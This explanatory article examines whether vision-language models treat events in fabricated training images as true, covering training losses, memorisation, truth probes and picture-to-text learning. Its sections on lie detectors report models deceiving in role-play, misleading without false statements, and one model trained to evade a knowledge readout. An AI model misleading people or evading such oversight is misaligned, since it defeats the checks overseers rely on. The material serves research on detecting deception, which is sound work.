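# Whether AI models treat events in their training images and video as true, and how training data shapes what they believe

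## How does a model learn from images and video, and what would count as a belief?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Its developers train a network on a very large amount of material, much of it from the public web, by adjusting the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that material well. The first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Finetuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen set of material.

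The web also contains fabricated media, which are images, video or documents that present an invented event as real. Some of it can end up in training sets. Whether a model then treats the event as true depends on what the training procedure rewards and on what it would mean for software to treat anything as true.

### How pictures and video get into training

Most current systems join a vision encoder to a language model through a small network called a connector. The encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, the connector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes picture and text as one sequence of tokens (a text token is a word or a piece of one). *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a design of this kind. The team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly two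 trillion more, and finally on another 100 billion with an emphasis on long documents and long videos.

The simplest training example is a picture with its caption, or with the alt-text that a web page's code attaches to it. Developers also use whole pages and books with the pictures left in place among the text. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025), a report on a smaller model, lists both kinds, along with documents from the web and captioned video.

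Models mostly receive video as a sample of still frames with some text. The text can be transcribed speech. HowTo100M, a 2019 project, trained a model to match text with video using a hundred million narrated clips. It is listed in the bibliography of *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models. Now a captioning model often writes the text. Qwen3-VL's developers put a written timestamp before each group of frames and paired long videos with machine-written descriptions of the story.

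A unified multimodal model, which both understands and generates images, can also learn from training examples in which text is the input and a picture is the target output. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, built such examples around invented people and objects. One pairs a request for an image of "Arvenbrock's jersey" with a picture of a shirt bearing the number 10, which appears only in the picture.

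### What the training objectives reward

For a captioned image, training minimises a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(tokenᵢ | image, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image and the caption so far. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so it is small when those probabilities were high.

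Suppose someone fabricates a photograph of a ruined bridge and posts it with the caption "The Alder Bridge collapsed on 3 May". The real bridge is still standing. Early in training, the model gives "collapsed" a probability of 0.01 at that position, so the word adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. Training adjusts the weights until the probability reaches 0.5 and the word adds only 0.69. At each step, the pressure to raise the word's score is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.5 over the same period. The pressure is therefore strongest for words the model finds unlikely, whether or not they are true.

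The formula contains only a picture, some words and the model's own probabilities. If the bridge really had fallen, the same picture and caption would have produced the same loss and the same change to the weights.

Whether an event happened can still affect training through what other documents say about it. Suppose ten captions in the training set begin "The Alder Bridge" under similar pictures, and seven continue with "collapsed" and three with "reopened". If p is the model's probability for "collapsed" and "reopened" gets the rest, the average loss on that word is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The model's probability therefore approaches the share of reports that make the claim, not the chance that the claim is true. The two are usually close for well-covered events, which is a large part of why predicting text yields so much accurate knowledge. The match is worse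 for invented events because there may be no reports that contradict them, since people rarely report that a bridge is still standing.

Other objectives reward other things. Contrastive training, the usual way to teach an encoder which text goes with which image, takes a batch of images and captions and scores every pairing by the similarity of their vectors. Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026), in *NewsRECON*, used it to connect news photographs with articles. In its common form the loss for one image is

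−log [ exp(s(image, own caption)) / Σⱼ exp(s(image, captionⱼ)) ]

where s is the similarity, up to a scaling constant, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The loss falls when the image sits closer to its own caption than to the rest. A convincing fake of a fallen bridge sits very close to a caption about a fallen bridge, so it does well here.

This also affects the training data, because developers use contrastive models to clean it. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a filter that keeps an image-text pair only if CLIP, a widely used contrastive model, scores their similarity above 0.3. Because the score measures relevance, the filter removes images with unrelated captions but lets through fabrications whose image and caption agree.

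Image generation has its own loss. Zhou, Yu and colleagues, in *Transfusion* (2024), trained one model to predict the next token of text and to produce images by diffusion, which means recovering a picture from noise. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, used a version called flow matching. They take the encoded picture z₀, mix it with random noise ε to get zₜ = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀, and train the model to predict the direction from the noise to the picture:

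L = E ‖v(zₜ, t, context) − (z₀ − ε)‖²

The overall objective is a weighted sum of the image loss and the text loss, with weights of 3 and 1. The image loss rewards a picture like the training picture, given the surrounding context. A model that draws the Alder Bridge in ruins when the prompt names the bridge would score well on the fabricated example, and again no term depends on the bridge's actual condition.

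A model can also learn from video without any text. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small language model in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, observing that current multimodal models use video mainly through text. They sampled one frame every five seconds from about seven million YouTube clips and trained the model to predict the vector for the next image patch, with no captions and no text loss. After identical instruction training, the model scored 2.9 points higher on video benchmarks and 5.1 points higher on image benchmarks than a copy without the video stage. Its scores on knowledge and common-sense questions stayed within 1.4 points of the copy's. These benchmarks test general skills rather than knowledge of events in the clips, so they cannot rule out that the model learned about some event. Still, the training objective rewards predicting how things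 look from one frame to the next, so it is hard to see how the model would learn the name Alder from footage of a falling bridge, even if it learned something about falling bridges.

### Where the name, date and place come from

In the bridge example, the caption loss conditions on an image that shows rubble, so a model can raise the probability of "collapsed" by using the picture, without storing anything about this particular bridge. It cannot do the same for "Alder" or "3 May" unless the photograph shows them, for instance on a sign or a calendar. To predict those words, it has to store a link from the scene to the name and date, which it learns from the text.

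To test how much models can infer from pixels alone, Tonglet and colleagues gave five open models news photographs from *The New York Times*, without captions, and asked when and where they were taken. The models identified the exact date in 0.8 to 3.2% of cases. They identified the location in 16.0 to 32.5%, presumably because buildings, signs and landscapes reveal it. These were small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But a higher score would not show that the date could be read from the pixels. Tonglet and colleagues point out that newer models have learned more about past events, so some of them will recognise the occasion.

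Research on captions supports the same conclusion. *CapsFusion* (2023) compared models trained on original web captions with a model trained on captions that another model wrote from the pictures. The original captions produced strong knowledge of the real world, while the machine-written ones produced generic concepts, so a model trained on them might recognize a bridge but not identify which one. Developers responded by combining the two. *BLIP3-KALE* (Awadalla, Xue and colleagues, 2024) merged detailed machine-written descriptions with factual alt-text for 218 million images, and the Qwen team's captioning model likewise uses the original text that came with each picture.

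Merging preserves the source text's false claims along with its true ones. The recaptioning model for GLM-4.5V is meant to preserve "the factual accuracy of the source text", but if the source is wrong, a faithful rewrite repeats the error in more fluent prose. Our false caption might become a careful paragraph about broken spans and twisted steel at the Alder Bridge after its collapse on 3 May. The captioning model can also add its own errors. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports raising the share of captions free of invented content from 48.3% to 77.9%, which still leaves invented content in more than one in five.

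### Reproducing, repeating and relying

After this training, a model might go wrong about the Alder Bridge in three ways. A unified model might draw the ruins when asked for a picture of the bridge. A model might answer that the bridge collapsed on 3 May when asked what happened to it. And a model asked for a lorry route across the river might give a longer one that avoids the bridge, even if the request doesn't mention a collapse.

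A model can draw an image accurately and still describe it wrongly in words. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. Nine posters is a small sample, but the gap is large, and it means that a reproduced picture is poor evidence of what the model will say. Repeating a sentence is also weak evidence that the model believes it. A model may complete "The Alder Bridge collapsed on" with "3 May" because it has memorised the string (stored it well enough to reproduce it), and still plan a lorry's route across the bridge.

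The detour is the most interesting case because the claim has begun to affect the model's answers to other questions. Here, a belief is a claim that the model asserts and acts on consistently across contexts. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes a similar view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make rational sense given those beliefs and desires.

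Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions with different wordings and purposes, including a request for a probability, several bets and a practical decision. They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case, and that it governed each yes-or-no decision by a simple rule:

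logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β above zero

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(z/(1 − z)), and α and β are fitted separately for each question. A higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If the model has something like a belief, an observer should be able to infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

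That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for some models. It is weaker evidence about fabricated media, because the prompt gave the facts of each case and nobody had trained the models on a falsehood. Whether a planted claim comes to play the same role is a question of belief depth, which needs separate tests.

Some philosophers would object to the word altogether. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every one of their results and still deny that models believe anything. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise a different worry: even if models have degrees of confidence, the usual experiments may not track them, in which case most published attributions are false. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), set out four conditions that an internal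 state should meet before anyone calls it a belief, and allow that models may contain no such state. (Truth probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activity, are one attempt to look.)

The behavioural definition doesn't settle the metaphysics of belief, which seems fine for the lorry driver. Keeling and Street's worry is harder to set aside because it also applies to behavioural tests. It is a good reason to require consistency across many questions and to give little weight to a single answer.

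### Weights and context

A model can also receive the fabricated photograph after training. A user may upload it, or the system may find it through retrieval, which means fetching outside pages or images in response to a question and adding them to the prompt. The photograph may completely change the model's answer, but it does not change the model's weights, so it has no effect on a new conversation that does not include it.

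Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model (the weights) from an instance (the weights plus whatever text is in the context). They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before. So two instances of the same model can reach different beliefs even without outside material.

Retrieved material can change the answers much more. When Tonglet and colleagues put three news articles into the prompt with each photograph, one model gave the exact location 33.4% of the time, up from 16.0%, without any additional training. But in a hand-checked sample of 50 photographs, the articles led another model to correct a wrong location five times and to abandon a right one six times.

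Anyone who wants to know what a model learned in training therefore has to ask it in a fresh conversation, with no image attached and no web search. Otherwise, an answer such as "it collapsed on 3 May" may come only from material in the conversation.

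## How does remembering a report differ from knowing that it is true?

Suppose that, in a new conversation with no image or web search, a model answers that the Alder Bridge collapsed on 3 May. The answer must come from its weights. They may store the false caption nearly word for word, or they may store a claim that the model pieced together from many texts and also uses when it plans lorry routes. The model lacks verified knowledge in both cases, which here means a claim supported by evidence independent of the report containing it.

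It is fairly easy to measure whether a model has stored a report word for word, but much harder to measure whether it believes the report. Even a perfect measurement of belief would not show whether the reported event, such as a bridge collapse, happened.

### Measuring memorisation

A model has memorised training material if someone can reconstruct the material from the model. Researchers usually show this by extraction, or getting the model to output the material. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens from a known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails.

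Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a finer measure, the probability that the model produces the exact continuation:

p = Pr(token₅₁ | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token₅₂ | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token₁₀₀ | tokens 1–99)

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted when p reached 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. Text the model cannot have seen falls far below that threshold. They ran the same test on a novel that came out after Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³%.

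They then tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books, moving this 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but practically all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", and with some help at the chapter breaks, it regenerated the whole of *Harry Potter* with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection, from any of the models. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of any particular text it has memorised.

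Commercial chat systems recite less. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on eleven copyrighted books. Most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two. The systems date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. A low score also doesn't rule out memorization, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that a chat model can hold text that it doesn't recite on request.

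The standard pass-or-fail test can also miss much of the text a model has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares methods on *The Great Gatsby* and the older Llama 2 70B. The pass-or-fail test extracted 7.24% of the passages, while the probability measure extracted 20.91%. A continuation with a single changed comma also fails an exact test, so the paper develops a search for near-copies that tolerates a few edits.

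### What repetition does

Repetition in the training data probably explains much of why a model would memorise *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim*. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models emit more memorised text when the model is larger, the prompt is longer or the training data contains more copies of that text.

Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They could extract text from only four small areas of the book. These contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, which were very likely in the model's training data from elsewhere on the web.

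A model can memorize a sequence from inexact copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted artificial sequences in training data and measured how well a test could distinguish them from sequences the model had never seen (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With ten exact copies, the score was 0.90. Changing four tokens in the repeats lowered it only to 0.87, and changing roughly a third of the tokens lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a sequence that appeared once.

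This matters for fabricated reports because they spread in slightly different versions. If ten websites each change a few words of the Alder Bridge story, a developer who deletes only exact duplicates will keep all ten. Together, they will strengthen the model's memory of the original almost as much as ten exact copies would.

### Storing a text and learning from it

One weakness of defining memorization by extraction is that a model may output a string because it can work it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that is good at arithmetic could produce the number without having stored it.

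Their alternative measures memorisation by compression. A text that a model finds probable takes fewer bits to write down with that model's help: −log₂ p(x) bits for a text x. So they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits ≈ max(0, log₂ [p_trained(x) / p_reference(x)])

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode the caption about the Alder Bridge, mostly for the name and the date, and the trained model needs 20, then the trained model stores about 40 bits of information specific to this caption. The figure is zero for a sentence that any competent model would predict equally well, even if the sentence was in the training data.

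To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights), on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, with no pattern to help a model guess them. Storage levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they added. If that rate holds for much larger models, one with eight billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of a recent model of that size at around seven terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the estimate would have to be enormously wrong for the model to be able to store all its training text.

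A repeat of the experiment used ordinary web text with duplicates removed. As the training set grew, the models completed fewer training passages exactly, until they did no better on these than on passages they had never seen. At that point, every exact completion came from general skill with language.

### Where memory and belief come apart

A model can recite a claim that it elsewhere calls false. Most models will finish "The moon is made of green" with "cheese" but answer "rock" when asked what the moon is made of. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce a whole novel about a school for wizards, but that is no reason to think it believes the school exists.

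A model can also assert a claim without being able to reproduce any source for it, and this is probably far more common than the reverse. Llama 3.1 70B could recite well under 1% of the passages in Books3, but that doesn't mean it learned nothing from the rest. Morris and colleagues found cases in which a statistical test identified training passages very reliably (a score of 0.97) although the model could not complete any of them. So the caption may still be the reason a model asserts that the collapse happened, even if the model can't reproduce the caption.

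Extraction therefore does not show whether a model treats a claim as true. Asking the model is better, but its answer can reflect an instruction or a role rather than what the model treats as true, so some researchers examine its internal workings.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to sort statements into those the model treats as true and those it treats as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced a version that needs little more than averaging.

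They began with simple statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They fed each statement to a Llama 2 model and recorded the activations at the final punctuation mark, in one of the middle layers. They chose that spot after an experiment in which they copied activations from a true sentence about Toronto into the model as it processed a false one about Chicago. Copying the activations at that spot made the model more likely to label the false sentence "TRUE".

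The next step is to average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This gives a direction that points from "false" to "true". A new statement with activations x gets the score σ(θ·x), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the probe labels the statement true if the score is above 0.5. They first shift the activations so that their overall average is zero. For example, suppose the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, with μ⁺ = (2, 1) and μ⁻ = (−2, −1). Then θ = (4, 2). A new statement with activations (1, −0.5) gives θ·x = 4 − 1 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95, so the probe labels it true.

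Probes can work on subjects they weren't trained on, which suggests that they learn more than something about city names. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models, which have 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The probes also detect more than how likely a sentence is. Llama 2 70B assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Truth and probability were negatively correlated (r = −0.63) across the negated city statements. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on these statements.

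Finally, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations while the model read false statements and labeled them true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths, the best direction for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. Subtracting that direction while the model read true statements had the reverse effect and scored 0.97. This is good evidence that the model uses the information. However, the direction from the likely-versus-unlikely probe, which is poor at detecting truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, and they could not explain why.

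### What the probes may be reading

The method grew out of a dispute in which Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier kinds of probe and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For instance, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" could fail on sentences containing "not". They used LLaMA 30b, according to their own summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. That early model is now very dated.

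Marks and Tegmark later got better results on this problem by training on statements together with their negations. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection, a conceptual one, is that probes of this sort are unlikely to find a model's beliefs even if it has them. One reason is that a probe learns from examples, and many properties can fit the same examples. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial statements. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it is the main problem with fabricated media. If every report in the training set says the Alder Bridge is in the river, that claim is commonly reported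 but false. We cannot tell which of these two properties a probe is tracking if it learned only from cases where they agree.

Other tests have found further gaps. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, which a probe for falsehood is not suited to detecting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that some detectors fail on role-play and some rely on spurious correlations. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to evade their own readout of its knowledge, and they recommend using the readout as one signal among several. That seems like sound advice for truth probes in general. A high score for the claim that the bridge collapsed is a reason to ask the model more questions about the bridge.

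### Why a model's beliefs are hard to establish

Testing such a detector requires examples in which it is already clear what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough of these examples. They focus mainly on AI systems that deceive on purpose, but most of their argument applies to belief in general.

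Under one approach, we attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour, much like the behavioural definition used here. This often works with animals because their desires are easy to guess. If a hungry dog walks past a closed cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. A chat model also does little except produce text, so when it contradicts itself, there is often no other action to show which statement to take seriously.

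The usual workaround is to ask the model the same thing under two different prompts. In the test conversations used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This assumes that changing the prompt doesn't change what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, and the researchers found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answers were honest.

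In another test, a prompt cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture, as a novelist might, and it almost always dropped the role when asked to stop role-playing. A false answer can therefore come from role-playing as well as from a changed belief. It can also be a reflex learned in training. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

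In the bridge example, a model that would otherwise deny the collapse may describe it vividly if the prompt begins "You are a reporter at the scene of the Alder Bridge disaster". Researchers who train a model on invented documents would still have to test whether it believes them. Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about testing models that act, such as coding agents, because a model's actions, such as choosing a lorry's route, can contradict what it says.

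They also distinguish a known falsehood, where a model believes one thing and says another, from a statement that is simply wrong, such as a wrong answer about an event because the model's training data stop too early. No one should expect a lie detector to catch this second kind of error. A model that has absorbed the Alder Bridge caption makes the same kind of error, because it sincerely repeats something false that it learned.

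### What verification would require

Verifying the collapse means finding evidence that would probably look different if the bridge were still standing. More reports help only if they are independent. Suppose the odds that the bridge fell on 3 May start at 1 to 10,000, and a report of a collapse is ten times as likely if the bridge fell as if it didn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by ten, so four bring the odds to even. Ten copies of a single report multiply the odds by ten only once, to 1 to 1,000.

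Training does not discount repeated copies of a report. If a caption appears ten times in the training data, training adjusts the model's weights toward it ten times, and the work on repetition found that models remember repeated text better. How well a model remembers a report therefore depends heavily on how widely the report circulated, and a popular fabrication can circulate more widely than its correction.

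Verifying a report also means dating its pictures, because a real photograph of a fallen bridge may show a different collapse from years earlier. An investigator would look for the picture's first appearance online, compare the weather and any building work with other records, and try to find someone who crossed the bridge on 4 May. Models get little of this information from the picture itself. In the test by Tonglet and colleagues, they could hardly ever date a news photograph from the image alone.

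Checking a photograph also involves finding out who took it and whether anyone has altered it. The original file may help, as may a provenance record, which is information attached to a file about where it came from and how someone made or edited it. In the usual training formats, the model receives only the pixels and some text, so it never sees such a record unless the developer writes it into the text. Even a sound record can establish that a camera took the picture on 3 May but leave open whether the bridge in it is the Alder Bridge.

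A model can partly verify the claim from its weights alone by checking whether it fits everything else the model has learned. For example, it may have learned that the Alder Bridge is a stone arch, while the photograph shows broken suspension cables, or that a marathon crossed the bridge in June. This check can expose a careless fabrication, but a careful one will pass, especially if it concerns an obscure bridge the model knows nothing else about.

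The rest of the checking requires access to the world. A model can't call the highway authority, open the original file or learn what happened after its training data end. It also can't count its independent sources, because training adjusts its weights but doesn't give it a list of the documents used. It may answer that three newspapers confirmed the collapse, but that is another remembered claim that someone has to check in the same way as the first.

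## Can a model learn a fact from pictures alone?

So far, the false claim about the Alder Bridge has reached the model through a caption. But a photograph also shows details that nobody writes down. Suppose the fabricated picture shows two of the bridge's arches lying in the river, and no caption gives the number. If a model trained on the picture could later say, in a text-only conversation, that two arches fell, it would have learned that fact from the image itself.

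In experiments, models rarely learn a fact from pictures alone. They can often draw a detail they cannot state, and they do better when the claim appears in the text beside a picture.

### Facts that only the picture shows

Li and colleagues ran a direct test with 350 invented facts about a fictional place called MagicWorld. They wrote 50 facts for each of seven categories: the colour of a font, the number of items in a collection, the shape of a badge, the arrangement of stripes on a flag, the larger of two countries on a map, the number on a player's jersey and the title of a book. An image model drew each object and edited the drawing to place the object in different scenes. This gave about 25 pictures per fact and 8,552 in total.

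Each picture came with a caption that named the object but left out the fact. The caption for Lomarra's badge, for example, describes wine-red enamel, a gold border, a beige tablecloth and a potted succulent, but not the badge's triangular shape. A language model checked the captions for hints, and a vision-language model checked that the pictures showed the right value.

Li and colleagues then trained three unified multimodal models (BAGEL, GLM-Omni and SenseNova-U1) to draw the pictures from the captions. They added 10,000 unrelated questions and answers to teach the models the question-and-answer format. Finally, they asked the models questions such as "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" without showing an image.

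BAGEL answered 8.86% of the questions correctly, GLM-Omni 14.57% and SenseNova-U1 20.00%. Guessing among the possible values would score 15.96%, and a model can score lower than that if it gives answers that aren't among those values. Only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing, and most of its lead came from the maps, where it named the larger country in 34 of 50 cases. Guessing between the two countries would do that well less than 1% of the time, but with three models and seven kinds of fact, one such score could still be luck. The results are therefore weak evidence for what Li and colleagues describe as direct but uneven transfer from images to language.

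The drawings were much better. BAGEL drew the correct value in 31.43% of cases, GLM-Omni in 54.00% and SenseNova-U1 in 61.14%. SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it correctly in text. It drew 98% of the badges in the right shape, but its text answers about their shape were right 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five shapes.

The comparison somewhat favours the drawings, because the drawing test reused prompts from training and the text questions were new. Still, a model can't draw 44 of 50 arbitrary jersey numbers correctly unless it has stored them. The model therefore had the numbers but could not retrieve them when answering in text. But BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 drew none of the flag stripe patterns correctly, so they may never have learned them.

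### Why a model can draw what it cannot say

A model can learn to draw a fact but fail to report it in words, even when the training changes only weights that it also uses to write text. Aerni and colleagues, who found the gap between ChatGPT-5's drawings and descriptions of film posters, tested this on two smaller open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained the models to draw 600 synthetic portraits from invented names, changing only the weights of the language model, which also writes the text answers. The models drew people's eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories about three times as accurately as they reported them. The reports were barely better than guessing, even though the questions were multiple choice.

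Another experiment used made-up words for shapes, positions, colours and patterns; "pectatinul", for example, might stand for red. The models could draw combinations of these words that they had never seen in training, so they had not just memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but it did worse than chance when asked in text which position a word stood for.

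Aerni and colleagues suggest that the order of the training data is the cause. A web page often shows a film's title followed by its poster, but seldom by a full written description of the poster. They compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to recall the same fact when given B. On this account, training on pictures of the ruined Alder Bridge would help a model get from the bridge's name to an image, but would do little to help it get from the name to the words "two arches".

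A model that can't reliably put what it learned from pictures into words may still give an answer. About three quarters of the errors in ChatGPT-5's descriptions were wrong or invented details rather than omissions, although the prompt asked it to put accuracy before completeness. One description gave Harry Potter a wand where the poster shows a sword. So even if a model was trained on pictures of the Alder Bridge collapse, the vivid details in its description may not come from them.

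In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford trained small models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For one run, they removed every caption and question that mentioned yellow objects but kept the yellow objects in the image-generation data. The model learned to draw yellow things, but it answered questions about them no better than a model that had never encountered yellow. The same happened with other colours and with shapes. Learning to draw something may still make it easier to learn about it in words later.

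They then trained both models for another 2,000 steps on data that also included the missing colour or shape in words. The models that had already learned to draw it caught up faster, and their average accuracy across the colours and shapes was 13 to 27 percentage points higher during this stage. Yellow is a general concept rather than a claim about a particular bridge, so this result may not apply to events. But it raises the possibility that pictures of a fabricated event could leave a model's text answers unchanged and still help it learn the story faster from a later article.

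### Linking pictures to answers

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the models to describe in words what they could draw. They split the 50 objects of each kind in half. For one half, they added ten written questions and answers per object. They tested the models on the other half, whose facts still appeared only in pictures.

Li and colleagues then added another type of example for the first half, in which the model reasons in text, draws the object, describes its drawing and answers the question. They call this interleaved alignment. The test was still a text question with no image. In a last variation, they let the model draw the object before answering the test question.

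The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven kinds of fact.

| Model | Pictures only | With written answers for other objects | With interleaved examples for other objects | Interleaved, drawing before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.86 | 15.43 | 17.14 | 20.57 |
| GLM-Omni | 14.57 | 12.57 | 26.86 | 41.14 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.00 | 28.00 | 28.57 | 34.86 |

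The first column seems to cover all 50 objects of each kind and the others only the 25 test objects, so small differences between columns mean little. But after training with written answers for other objects, SenseNova-U1 named the larger country on all 25 test maps, a result that coin tosses would produce about once in 33 million tries. It also gave the right shape for 68% of the test badges. Unless some captions still contained hints after the caption check, the model must have learned these facts from the pictures. These results are much stronger evidence of that than its original 34 out of 50.

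GLM-Omni gained little from the written answers but a lot from the interleaved examples, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 64% on badges and from 0% to 40% on flags. To check whether the drawing mattered, Li and colleagues kept these examples but stopped training the model on their images. Its average score fell from 26.86% to 13.71%, close to its score with written answers alone. They ran this check only on GLM-Omni.

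All three models scored 0% on jersey numbers and book titles for the test objects, with or without the interleaved examples. For objects whose answers they had seen in writing, they answered about 72% of the jersey questions and 76 to 96% of the title questions correctly. The number of possible answers may explain why these facts did not transfer. A badge has one of five shapes, so the model only needs to connect the object to a word it has practised using as an answer. There are 100 possible jersey numbers, and a title could be almost anything.

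Drawing the jersey before answering raised GLM-Omni's score from 0% to 36%, SenseNova-U1's to 20% and BAGEL's to 4%. In one example, SenseNova-U1 answered that the number on Dulmark's jersey was 69. When it drew the jersey first, it drew a 31 and read the correct answer off its own picture. A text-only question can therefore miss what a unified model has absorbed from a fabricated photograph, so it helps to ask for a picture as well.

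Li and colleagues also looked at whether a correct drawing predicts a correct text answer. If T is a correct answer and I a correct image, they measured

Δ = Pr(T | I) − Pr(T | not I)

This gap was 36 percentage points (44% − 8%) for SenseNova-U1 with interleaved training, 21 for BAGEL and 8 for GLM-Omni. These figures combine all seven kinds of fact, so the gaps may arise partly because some kinds are easier than others in both tests. Even SenseNova-U1 gave a wrong text answer for more than half of the facts it drew correctly.

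### When pictures are only input

Many vision-language models can't generate images and are usually trained only to predict text. A detail in a picture therefore affects their training only if it helps them predict the words that go with it.

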